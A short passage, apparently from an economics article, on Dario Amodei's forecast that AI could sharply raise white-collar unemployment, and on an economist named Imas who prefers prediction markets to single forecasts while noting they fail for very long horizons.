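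Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, according to Chicago Booth Review. With unemployment now at 4%, that would put about 10 million to 27 million more Americans out of work. Nothing on that scale has happened, but the five years have not yet passed. Even if unemployment did rise that much, the rise alone would not show that the jobs were permanently lost.

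Imas doubts that any one economist's forecast is worth much and would prefer prediction markets, in which people bet on an outcome and the price combines their opinions. A market in next year's unemployment rate would pay out quickly, but few people would have reason to bet on the labour content of electronics in 2060, because their money would be tied up for more than 30 years.
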